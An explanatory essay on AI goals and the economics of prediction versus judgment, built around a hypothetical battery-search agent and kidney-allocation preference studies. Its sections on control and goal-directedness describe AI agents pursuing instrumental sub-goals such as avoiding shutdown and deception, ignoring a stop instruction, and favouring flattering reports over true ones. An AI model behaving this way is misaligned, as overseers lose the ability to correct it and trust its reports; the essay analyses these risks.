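# Can AI drive progress when people supply its goals?

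## What does it mean for people to supply an AI system's goals?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translation, diagnosis or writing software, and people supply the goals for almost all of it. Some economists describe AI as a prediction machine that lowers the cost of forecasting and leaves people to judge which outcomes are worth having. This description predates current systems, which can work for hours on a single instruction, and researchers now disagree about how much of it still applies. They disagree partly because the phrase "people supply the goals" is imprecise. Several different people give an AI system its goals, and they do so at several points.

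In a hypothetical case, a battery company wants a cheaper cathode, the electrode that accounts for much of the cost of a lithium battery. An engineer gives an AI system access to the scientific literature, a simulation program and an account with an outside testing laboratory. Before going home, she types one sentence: "Find a cathode material that costs at least 20% less than ours and stores as much energy."

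Goals enter this job in four places:

1. The training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. The developer's researchers set it, long before the battery company becomes a customer.
2. The developer's standing rules, which apply to every customer.
3. The user's instruction, here the engineer's one sentence.
4. The sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that the system adopts in order to reach the goal it was given. The system sets these itself, while it works.

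### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Prediction means using known information to generate missing information, which need not be about the future. An estimate of how much charge an untested battery compound will hold is a prediction, and so is a guess at the next word of a sentence. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are at first trained only to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. Developers feed the model the sentence up to "unhappy in its own", and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "way" slightly more probable. After enough repetitions on enough text, the model continues almost any passage plausibly. The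 training objective at this stage is to predict the next word accurately, and it includes no goal about batteries.

Training on text prediction alone produces a poor assistant. In a later phase, people or other AI models rate the model's responses, and the developer trains it to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. Developers also set tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and score the result. Such a score is a reward, a number that training uses to make the behaviour that earned it more likely. Text prediction pushes a model towards what a chemist would probably write, while reward pushes it towards whatever gets the task marked as finished, which is usually but not always the same as doing the task.

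The training objective does not determine what forms inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, though they had never described the board to it. A representation of the board helped the model predict moves, so training produced one. An aim might arise in the same way, as a by-product that happened to raise the score, and the developer would not necessarily know about it.

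The trained model can be a predictor or an agent, depending on how the engineer uses it. A predictor answers questions or gives probabilities and takes no other action. If she asks how much energy a certain compound would store and then decides for herself what to test, she is using the model as a predictor and gives it little of her goal. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what happens. The same model becomes an agent if she gives it the laboratory account and tells it to find a material.

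### Rules, instructions and the steps nobody wrote

The developer's standing rules might forbid help with weapons, or require the system to ask before it spends money. The model learns these rules partly through the ratings in training and partly from a system prompt, which is text it receives before anything the user types. The engineer probably never sees the system prompt. If the cheapest candidate needs a dangerous solvent, her sentence doesn't cover that, and the developer's rules may determine what the system does.

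A developer can intend one source of goals to override another, but that doesn't guarantee that the model's goals will be ordered that way. Goldstein and Levinstein write that pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and user instructions all shape an agent's behaviour at once, "with no clear unified goal hierarchy". So when a system behaves oddly on the second day of a search, it may be hard to tell which of the four caused it.

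When people speak of supplying a goal, they usually mean the instruction, which leaves out much of what they want. The engineer asked for low cost and high energy, but she did not mention how many times the battery must recharge, whether it may catch fire, or whether the ore comes from a single mine. A colleague would fill in most of that without thinking. A stated goal is misspecified when it leaves out or distorts part of what the person wanted, and nearly every one-sentence instruction is misspecified to some degree.

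To achieve the goal in that sentence, the system has to pursue sub-goals, such as collecting prices, repairing a simulation that keeps crashing, ruling out compounds that contain cobalt and booking time at the laboratory. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents already break an objective into smaller ones, run tests and try again when a plan fails, often following a bullet-point plan that the agents wrote at the start. The engineer could read such a plan, but on a long job she may well not read all of it. Delegation means that she has handed over choices she won't review one by one.

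Most of these steps are harmless, but safety researchers worry more about the ones that would help with almost any goal. Having more computing time and not being switched off halfway, for example, would help an AI system find a cathode, find a drug or win at chess. Such sub-goals can appear even when no one has supplied a bad goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a key ingredient in many accounts of how AI could cause harm, for instance through resource acquisition or deception.

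### No goal, a borrowed goal, a goal that people can change

People in this debate often confuse three claims: that the system has no goal, that its goal came from a person, and that a person can still change its goal. "It only does what we tell it" can mean any of them. When people shift from one claim to another, they usually shift towards the more comforting one.

An AI system's makers can have a goal while the system has none. The 2011 essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot that a government department programmed to fire at blue things because the department's enemies wore blue uniforms. The essay argues that the goal belonged to the department and the code contained only a rule for firing, so crediting the robot with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world confuses the two levels. Similarly, the battery company might own a script that sorts known compounds by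 price. The script serves the company's goal but has none of its own, and if the price list is wrong, it will keep sorting by the wrong prices.

For the question of control, the more important distinction is between supplying a goal and being able to change it. By Tuesday, the engineer's agent has split the search among twenty copies of itself, queued sixty samples at the laboratory and written a small program that reorders any material that beats the best result so far. On Wednesday, the company's safety team finds that the most promising family of compounds burns too easily, so the engineer types a new instruction. Only one copy receives it. The other nineteen still have Monday's instruction, and the reordering program has no way to read messages. The company supplied every goal, but it can't change what the system is doing on its behalf simply by giving a new instruction.

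That is an infrastructure failure, and a competent firm could fix it with a stop button that reaches all the copies. The problem would be harder to fix if training had rewarded the model for finishing long tasks and the model had picked up a tendency along the way to treat interruptions as obstacles. It might then let the queued orders go through before acting on the new message. The engineer couldn't remove this tendency by changing her instruction. Only the developer could, by training the model further after somebody noticed the problem.

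*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues that the more firmly a system stores its goal, and the more steadily it pursues that goal as circumstances change, the harder it can be for people to predict its actions or intervene. The argument is about what could happen, and no count of cases supports it. But it identifies a real tension. An agent that forgot its goal whenever a simulation crashed would be useless to the battery company, yet the persistence that makes an agent useful might also make it hard to redirect.

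People can also control a goal that the system set itself. The system decided on its own to rule out cobalt, but if the engineer sees that decision in the log, she can quickly strike it out. So a goal's origin is weak evidence about who controls it now.

### When does a system have a goal at all?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He did not require that the goals be the system's own. In the same text, he described planning programs as starting with facts about the world and a statement of a goal, then working out a strategy. His earlier paper, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), asked what a robot must know about itself to "accomplish the tasks humans will give it". By McCarthy's 2007 definition, the battery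 agent could be extremely intelligent even though its whole purpose came from one sentence an engineer typed.

The definition leaves "goal" unexplained, so it does not settle whether a thermostat has one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward who has since denied that language models have goals, addressed this problem in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016). He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is useful for understanding its behaviour. Whether something has a goal then depends partly on who is watching and what they need to predict.

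Philosophers call the broader position interpretationism. It requires behaviour complex enough that beliefs and desires are the best explanation of it. The main rival, representationalism, requires internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in causing what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein apply both to language models and leave the matter open. One of their doubts is that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, which makes any desire we ascribe to it "parasitic on explicit instructions". That seems a weak reason to deny that the agent has the goal. A chemist whose manager tells her to find a cheaper cathode has that goal too, and it is no less real because it came from her manager. Their worry about instability is a better reason for doubt. If a small change in the wording of the prompt makes the system behave quite differently, it is hard to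 say that one goal was guiding it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on one system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, a maze written out as text and told it to reach a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, so the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time, and fetching the key was a clear example of a sub-goal that serves a supplied goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasteful moves were towards the key.

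Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the instruction did not always suppress this association. If they are right, two of the four places conflicted in the experiment, because what the model had learned in training worked against the user's instruction. The battery agent could go wrong in the same way. Chemists often praise high energy storage when they write about cathodes, so a model trained on that literature might favour it even when the engineer asked for low cost.

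The researchers also used small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but showed roughly where the model and the goal were. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's errors therefore came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, though someone who only counted wrong turns would have attributed them to the lack of a goal. Changing the goal by editing the internal activity was harder than reading it. In preliminary trials, edits altered the model's choices only when the researchers made them across all layers at once. The study covered one small model in a toy maze, and Arghal and colleagues say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems.

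A separate difficulty is that failure can come from inability. Everitt and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the system is capable of − random performance)

Suppose that random choices of material would save the company 2%, that the agent's measured abilities would allow it to save 22%, and that it in fact saves 12%. Its score is one half, because it gained 10 of the 20 percentage points it could have gained over random choice. To estimate the best performance, the researchers tested each component skill separately and simulated what the skills would achieve together. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 fell short of a full score on simple block-building tasks, often because they took too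 few measurements before they started to build. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the distinction between being unable to do something and not bothering to do it is still useful.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Its running example is a mouse in a maze with cheese at the end. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the same run through the maze fits all three. Similarly, the battery agent's week of diligent searching fits the goal of finding a cheaper material, producing a cheaper battery, or writing a report that the engineer will accept.

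They are right that one week's behaviour can't decide between these descriptions. But the descriptions imply different behaviour once a cheap material turns out to need an expensive factory, or a flattering report becomes easier to produce than a true one. The company needs to know what the agent will do in such cases, and it can learn a good deal by setting them up and watching, without first learning whether the agent has desires in the full philosophical sense.

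### Control and progress

Two questions remain about the engineer's agent, each with a different kind of evidence. The question of control is whether the engineer, her company or the developer can still correct or stop the agent once it is working, and whether it is pursuing what they intended. The question of progress is how much such systems can add to science and the economy if people keep choosing what the systems work on.

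Whether an AI can make progress with supplied goals and whether people can control it are separate questions. The agent might deliver an excellent cathode within a month even though nobody could have stopped it on Wednesday. The company would then have made progress, but it would have been lucky that it didn't need to stop the agent. Or the agent might obey every message at once and still get nowhere for two years, because the samples have to age in the laboratory and the managers can't agree on what they want. Someone can therefore consistently believe that supplied goals are enough for very fast progress but are a poor guarantee of control.

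## Why do some economists call AI a prediction machine?

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, presented the prediction-machine view to a general audience in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI like any other technology that makes something cheaper, in this case prediction. When a good gets cheaper, people use more of it, its substitutes lose value, and its complements, the things people use along with it, gain value. Agrawal used golf as an example in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *The Economics of AI* (2024). If clubs get cheaper, people buy more of them and then want more golf balls. By the same logic, cheaper machine prediction should make human forecasting less valuable and human judgment more valuable.

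Judgment here has the narrow meaning of working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. An early statement of the view, Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), uses a visit to the doctor to separate judgment from the rest of a decision. The doctor uses data from X-rays and blood tests to predict what each treatment would do, and then weighs the treatments in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family, which is judgment. The treatment is the action, and the recovery is the outcome. A machine could take over the prediction and leave the judgment to the doctor, even though a patient sees the whole process as one person's expertise.

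Many tasks can be turned into prediction, which makes the view stronger than it first sounds. Agrawal explained in the interview that developers feed an AI system thousands of professionally translated documents, and the system then predicts what a new English sentence would look like in Spanish. Few people who learnt Spanish at school, through rules and exceptions, would have called translation a prediction problem. He described driving and recognising objects in pictures in the same way. He even included inventing scientific hypotheses, where a system estimates how likely each combination of known facts is to succeed and then ranks the combinations. *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) extended the argument to tools that write and draw. To refute the view, a critic would therefore have to show that AI can also do the judging, not just list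 impressive things it can do.

### The chance of fraud and the cost of a mistake

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's working paper *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018) sets out the argument formally and introduces judgment with an example about credit cards. A bank must approve or refuse a payment. If it knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. Usually prediction gives it only a probability of fraud, so it also needs judgment, which means working out how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment and how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer.

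Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, states the rule for yes-or-no decisions of this kind. Applied to the bank, it says to refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is at least

τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of a false positive (refusing a legitimate payment) and c_FN is the cost of a false negative (approving a fraud).

Suppose a $200 payment has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank would lose the full $200 by approving a fraud. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost fees and irritation, the bank should refuse any payment whose chance of fraud is above 20/220, or about 9%, so it should refuse this one. But if the customer is stranded abroad and likely to close her account, a refusal might cost $100. The threshold rises to 100/300, or about 33%, and the bank should approve. The prediction is 15% in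 both cases, but the decision changes because wrongly refusing the customer costs more.

In general, the decision maker chooses the action x that maximises

E[u(x, θ) | s]

Here θ is the state of the world (fraud or no fraud), s is a signal about it (the fraud model's score), and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x in state θ. Textbook decision theory assumes the decision maker already knows u and lacks only information about θ. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, prediction improves knowledge of θ, but a person has to discover u by thinking, one state at a time.

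### Prediction alone, judgment alone, and both

The battery company from the previous section can illustrate the model. The numbers are invented because the working paper uses only symbols. The company must decide whether to switch to a new cathode. In one state, the new material charges faster than the old one, and in the other, it lasts longer. The two states are equally likely. Keeping the old cathode is the safe action and yields 1. Switching is risky because it yields 2 if customers care about the improvement but 0 if they don't. Before anyone has thought about whether customers will care, the company gives each improvement a 0.4 chance of mattering to them, independently of the other.

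**With neither prediction nor judgment**, switching is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 on average, so the company keeps the old cathode and gets 1.

**With perfect prediction alone**, the company learns whether the material will charge faster or last longer. Nobody has worked out whether either benefit is worth having, so switching is still worth 0.8 whichever one the AI predicts. The company doesn't switch and gets 1, so it gains nothing from the prediction.

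**With costless judgment alone**, the company knows the value of each improvement but not which one it will get. If both are worthwhile, which has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance, it switches and gets 2. If only one is worthwhile, which has a 0.48 chance, switching pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1, the same as staying. If neither is worthwhile, it stays and gets 1. The expected payoff is 0.16 × 2 + 0.84 × 1 = 1.16.

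**With both**, the company knows which improvement it will get and whether that improvement is worthwhile. It switches in the 40% of cases where the improvement is worthwhile and stays otherwise, so the expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.40.

Prediction therefore adds 0.24 for a company that has exercised judgment and nothing for one that hasn't. Judgment adds 0.16 without prediction and 0.40 with it. Economists call the two complements because each makes the other more valuable.

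Prediction alone has an expected payoff of zero largely because the company is assumed to start out equally ignorant about both improvements. Suppose instead that it already gave faster charging a 70% chance of being worthwhile and longer life only 10%. Switching would then be worth 1.4 whenever the AI predicted faster charging, and prediction alone would raise the expected payoff to 1.2. Most firms have some idea of what they want, so prediction is rarely useless to them. But the company still needs at least rough information about payoffs before a prediction can change what it does.

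### When better judgment makes prediction less valuable

Judgment was free in that example, but in the model it takes time. Suppose that each month of thought has a probability λ of settling whether an improvement is worthwhile, and that a payoff next month is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff today. The fraction of a payoff's value that survives the wait is then

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

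If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, λ̂ is about 0.91. Judgment is easy when λ̂ is near 1, and slow and expensive when λ̂ is low.

Prediction also saves people thought. Without a prediction, the company may have to consider whether faster charging and longer life would each be worth having. Once the AI predicts that the material will charge faster, the company no longer needs to consider longer life.

Proposition 2 in the working paper says that prediction and judgment are complements when λ̂ is below a certain threshold and substitutes when it is above. With the numbers used so far, the threshold is exactly 1, so the company never reaches the range where they are substitutes. If the old cathode pays 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.93 and both ranges appear:

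| Ease of judgment (λ̂) | Payoff without prediction | Payoff with perfect prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.19 |

At 0.90, thinking is worth the delay if the company has to do it only once, which is the case when it has a prediction. Without a prediction it might have to think twice, which is too slow to be worthwhile, so it keeps the old cathode. Easier judgment therefore helps only the company that has the prediction. Above 0.93, the company will think about both improvements even without a prediction. Quicker thought can then shorten two waits for it, but only one for a company with the prediction. Between 0.93 and 1.00, the payoff rises by 0.13 without prediction and by 0.11 with it, so the value of prediction falls slightly.

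According to the working paper's abstract, prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which sounds like the reverse of the proposition. The table suggests how both can be right. If judgment is very difficult, as at 0.70, the company doesn't exercise it even with a perfect prediction, so a small improvement in either changes nothing. The two reinforce each other when judgment is moderately difficult and become substitutes when it is easy, though prediction is still worth 0.19 to the company then.

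The value of judgment also depends on what the person is good at noticing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between spotting a hidden opportunity and spotting a hidden cost. Without a prediction, the company takes the safe action and would switch only if someone spotted a hidden opportunity. Once an AI predicts that the new cathode will perform well, the company plans to switch and would hold back only if someone spotted a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore raises the value of a chemist who realises that the material burns easily, and lowers the value of one who thinks of an extra use for it.

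Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), finds that "opportunity judgment" always complements cognitive tools. This doesn't contradict the point above, because the term there means recognising a chance to start or improve a process, which is a broader skill than noticing a hidden benefit of an action already under consideration. The paper also finds that judgment about payoffs, the kind in the original model, is not necessarily a complement, so better AI may not make every kind of human judgment more valuable.

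### Many situations, and automated decisions

Real decisions involve far more than two states, so Agrawal and colleagues consider a world with N states, of which an AI can identify the first m precisely. It can't tell the rest apart, so the decision maker takes the safe action in all of them. If N grows while the AI stays the same, both prediction and judgment lose value because a larger share of the states can't be told apart. If the AI improves and m grows, judgment gains value because it could change the decision in more situations.

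That conclusion depends on a person making the decision each time. If a situation is common enough, the firm already knows the best action and can program it. Let k be the number of situations that the firm has automated in this way, let μᵢ be the probability of situation i, and let G = vR + (1 − v)S be the expected payoff once the right action is clear, where R is the high payoff from the risky action, v is its probability and S is the safe payoff. The total is then

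V = Σ(i ≤ k) μᵢG + λ̂ Σ(k < i ≤ m) μᵢG + Σ(i > m) μᵢS

Only the middle term contains λ̂, because only there does somebody have to stop and think.

Suppose a bank faces 100 equally common kinds of suspicious payment. Its AI can identify 50 of them, and the bank has programmed a response to 30. Staff judge the other 20, and a default rule covers the 50 that the AI can't identify. If the AI learns to identify 20 more, the number of kinds that staff must judge doubles to 40. If the bank then studies their decisions and programs responses to 20 of those kinds, staff judge 20 again. If it programs responses to all 40, they have none left to judge. The effect of better prediction on human work therefore depends on how much of the staff's judgment the bank can program.

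Agrawal and colleagues present this division of labour as speculation. Under it, machines may also handle the most obscure cases, because if nobody can do better than a default rule, a machine can apply the rule as well as a person can. People would then work mainly on cases that are uncommon but still identifiable. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that when people judge these cases, firms may get the chance to study and program that judgment, which would move the cases to the machine.

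### The assumption that only people can judge

The model shows that information about states is worth more when someone also has information about payoffs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume, rather than show, that the payoff information must come from a person. In a footnote to the published version, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they write that if readers take the results as a statement about human comparative advantage, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". Their reason was that AI had no way to work out what a person values, except in some rudimentary experiments in closed environments.

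They have stated the assumption with varying confidence. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* calls judgment uniquely human "at the moment", while *Prediction Machines* says flatly that only humans provide it, because only humans can express how much they would gain from different actions. In the 2024 interview, Agrawal said there had been "zero advance" in machines having judgment. He explained judgment as, roughly, how bad someone considers a mistake to be, but he cited no test that could have detected an advance.

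Several results still hold without the assumption. A prediction is still useless to a decision maker, human or machine, that has no idea what any outcome is worth. Prediction and judgment are still complements over the same range, because λ̂ measures how quickly the payoffs become clear, whoever works them out. If the battery company's agent makes hundreds of choices overnight without asking anyone, it must be using something in place of u, such as rules from its developer, habits from training or a guess about what the engineer wants. That substitute may be poor, but the agent couldn't choose between actions without one.

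Gans has since given a reason to keep prediction and judgment separate, regardless of who does the judging. The bank could build its costs into the fraud model, for example by penalising a missed fraud ten times as heavily as a false alarm during training. Or it could train the model to estimate plain probabilities and apply the threshold afterwards. But building the costs in affects what the model learns. Suppose the data could distinguish payments with a 5% chance of fraud from payments with a 20% chance. Weighted training, combined with standard techniques that pull a model's scores towards the middle, might give both groups nearly the same score, and no threshold could then separate them.

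Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training on plain probabilities is at least as good as building in users' preferences, however they weigh different errors. One condition is that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable during training, and he notes that this can fail for some common ways of weighting errors. The proof also assumes that users apply the threshold correctly, so building in preferences may be better if busy staff would get it wrong. Chatbot developers already build in preferences when they train models on human ratings, a practice Gans analyses as an example. Today's models therefore don't fit a strict division in which the machine only predicts and the user supplies all the judgment.

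The claim that human work will become more valuable depends on the assumption. If a machine could work out the payoffs quickly and cheaply, good judgment would still raise the value of prediction, but the company wouldn't need to pay a person for that judgment. Even with the assumption, the model doesn't determine which people benefit. A radiologist examines a scan and tells another doctor what it probably shows, which is mostly prediction. If a machine does that better, someone must still decide whether a one-in-three chance of cancer justifies a biopsy, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist is the best person to decide. In *From prediction to transformation* (2022), they argue that the right to decide will move to wherever judgment is still needed, which could be a different job or department.

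Under this model, people may still not exercise the judgment they are best at. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people with limited attention may leave some decisions to a machine even when their own input would improve the result.

The boundary between prediction and judgment is also less firm than the assumption suggests, because the economists define prediction so broadly. If a system can predict a translation or a promising hypothesis, it might also predict a person's judgment. *Predicting Judgment*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines*, develops a similar idea using the example of driving. Driving involves thousands of small decisions, such as how to brake without making passengers uncomfortable. Writing down the right response to every situation is impractical, so developers train the cars instead.

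The Bayesian Investor Blog (2019), in a review of the book, accepted the division for the near term but doubted it would last many decades. The reviewer suggested that, with enough data and computing power, an AI could predict what a person would say after analysing the question. The payoffs would still be the person's own, but judgment in the model takes up someone's time, and a machine that could predict the answer would save most of that time.

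## Can AI learn what people value?

Economists disagree about whether AI could learn to predict people's judgments. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), Andrea Prat endorsed the Toronto group's model and added that judgment "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data".

Prat's example is university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on its past students and predict an applicant's grades fairly well, although it has grades only for applicants who got in and chose to come. In the long run, it wants graduates whose success and good conduct add to its reputation and finances. Prat expects grades to be related to that goal, but he says nobody is sure how. If the admissions office takes the applicants with the highest predicted grades, it is replacing the university's actual goal with one it can measure.

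Prat sees the same tension in how organisations reward their leaders. It is easy to check whether a dean admitted students who got high grades, but that may have little to do with the university's purpose. The university's long-term reputation is closer to that purpose, but it is so hard to assess that it gives the dean only a weak incentive. Prat suggests that organisations should reward judgment more as AI makes prediction easier.

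The example mixes a gap in the university's knowledge with a gap in its values. How a student's grades at 20 affect the university's reputation when she is 50 is a factual question. It is a prediction problem in the economists' broad sense, though the data are patchy and slow to arrive, and a university that had followed its graduates for forty years could begin to answer it. But the university cannot learn from any record of its graduates how much it should care about their ethics compared with their donations. Its trustees' past choices might give it some hints, and developers try to teach AI systems values in much the same way.

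### From choices to scores

People find it hard to say how much an outcome is worth to them, so developers usually show them two answers and ask which is better. The standard model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

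P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the battery company's agent drafts two reports for the engineer. Report A mentions that the cheapest material failed a fire test. Report B reads better but omits the test. If the current scores are r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and the model's predicted probability that she prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37) = 73%.

Training then compares this prediction with her actual choice. In the usual method, the size of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave that choice. If she picks A, the correction is 0.27, which widens the gap between the scores a little. If she picks B, the correction is 0.73, which narrows the gap by much more. After many thousands of comparisons, the scoring program, called a reward model, can score answers that no person has rated. The developer can then use its scores as the reward when training a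 chatbot.

The same method works for moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They modelled each patient's score as a weighted sum of features such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list, and estimated the weights from the choices. In this narrow sense, machines already learn payoffs, the part of a decision that only people supply in the formal model.

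### What the choices leave out

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions the same, so we can't tell from the engineer's choice of A whether both reports were good or both were useless.

The method can also make disagreement look like hesitation. A 73% preference for A could come from readers who each pick A about 73% of the time, or from a group in which 73% always want the fire test mentioned and 27% never do. If the developer pools the choices, both groups produce the same scores. A company might reasonably compromise for the first group, but someone needs to settle the dispute in the second.

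Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that language models tend to hide such disputes. They asked each model to make 14 choices about who should get a kidney, repeated each choice 60 times, and compared the answers with those of human participants. About 17% of the human choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.24% and 6.19% for the eight models compared. One person who answered the same questions 60 times might be fairly consistent too, so the figures don't show that the models reason badly. But a hospital that consulted one of these models would get the same answer almost every time on questions that divide people. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express indecision more often, though still not quite as people do. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer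 ones may behave differently.

Preferences also change. Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks and repeated six of the kidney choices in every session. On average, people reversed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers had error rates 5–16% higher than models trained on stable participants' answers, and their errors grew with time. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer features, and others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired. A developer would want to follow a real change of mind and ignore fatigue, but can't tell from the choice alone which one produced it.

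People's values are even harder to learn when they involve outcomes that nobody has compared. Suppose the company's customers have compared price with battery life, and charging speed with fire risk, but never price with fire risk. Their choices don't determine how large a discount would justify a slightly more flammable battery. A reward model will still produce a score by extrapolating from other comparisons. This is one reason some researchers want machines to stay uncertain about human wishes. Similarly, Prat points out that once a university announces a new admissions algorithm, applicants and their paid advisers will adapt to it, and no data can yet exist on how they will behave.

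### Goldfarb's revised view

Goldfarb, one of the three economists behind the prediction-machine view, revisited it in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors. Asked what the book got wrong, he said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and that self-driving cars had taken longer than he expected. He also thought the book had the wrong emphasis. It encouraged managers to identify the prediction problems in their organisations, then work out what data and judgment they needed. But when something becomes cheap, people also find uses for it that nobody had in mind, as they did when cheap arithmetic led to digital images and music. Goldfarb now thinks this may have been the book's biggest idea, and that it got lost.

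Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, asked whether prediction would gradually take over judgment. Goldfarb agreed that "in principle, with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", and that people would then move up to judgments that machines can't yet predict. He credited the idea to Prat's comment. Prat writes nearly the opposite in the published comment, so Goldfarb may have been thinking of something Prat said elsewhere.

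He gave three limits. There may never be enough data on some kinds of judgment, people's tastes change, and data never show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, so a system needs some model of cause and effect. The other host, Andrey Fradkin, objected that humans have that last problem too, and Goldfarb agreed. He suspected that language models build some kind of model of the world from their training text, though he knew of no rigorous work on it. The other two limits also apply to people, at least when they try to predict someone else's judgment. A new manager has little data on what the founder likes, and the founder may change her mind. The founder has an advantage over both the manager and the machine because she can simply decide.

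Goldfarb's fallback argument would hold even if machines became good at all of this. He argued that if their purpose is to help people, they will still need people's judgment to know what people want, however capable they are. He presented this as a limiting case and thought current systems were a long way from it. For now, people have to tell an agent what they want and check on it occasionally, because much of any goal is implicit. He didn't know whether machines would learn to infer the implicit part.

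The fallback keeps people necessary, but perhaps only as sources of data. A supermarket learns from its sales that customers want more oranges in January. It needs customers to learn this, but they don't decide what it stocks. An AI system might similarly learn what people want from their purchases, messages and complaints without asking them to decide anything. Nobody has to pay people for their data or give them a veto. People would be decision-makers only if their answer settled what happens, even when the system predicts that they will regret it.

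Elsewhere in the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb gave people a larger role. He described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. The man used to build tools, but now at least 20 people a week try to sell him one, and he chooses one or two. He knows which decisions his colleagues insist on controlling and who has the power to resist a change. Goldfarb accepted that an AI could do this in principle, but thought it was a long way off. He also warned that when a firm chooses a vendor, it delegates to that vendor its understanding of what matters. The few companies that build the leading models could gain extraordinary power this way, because their judgment goes into products that everyone else uses.

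### Has judgment become cheap?

Lauri Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that the economists' account is already out of date. When a model ranks job applications, drafts a list of possible diagnoses or writes a peer review, it produces what he calls competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. Other things then become scarce, such as claims somebody has checked, reliable records of how a judgment was made, a community's tolerance for delegating judgment to machines, and legitimacy, which he defines as the social authority to call a judgment authoritative. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgments that people trust, so in his view they now compete with the technology.

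His essay is an opinion piece and measures none of this. He also uses "judgment" more broadly than the economists, to cover selecting, ranking, attributing and certifying. A model that ranks 500 job applications by an employer's criteria has done a lot of selecting without working out what a good employee is worth. Judgment that is "competent-looking" may also not be competent. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026), which discusses journals and universities, calls such output "a counterfeit of judgment itself". If so, good judgment may be as scarce as before and harder to recognise, which is more plausible than the claim that judgment has become abundant.

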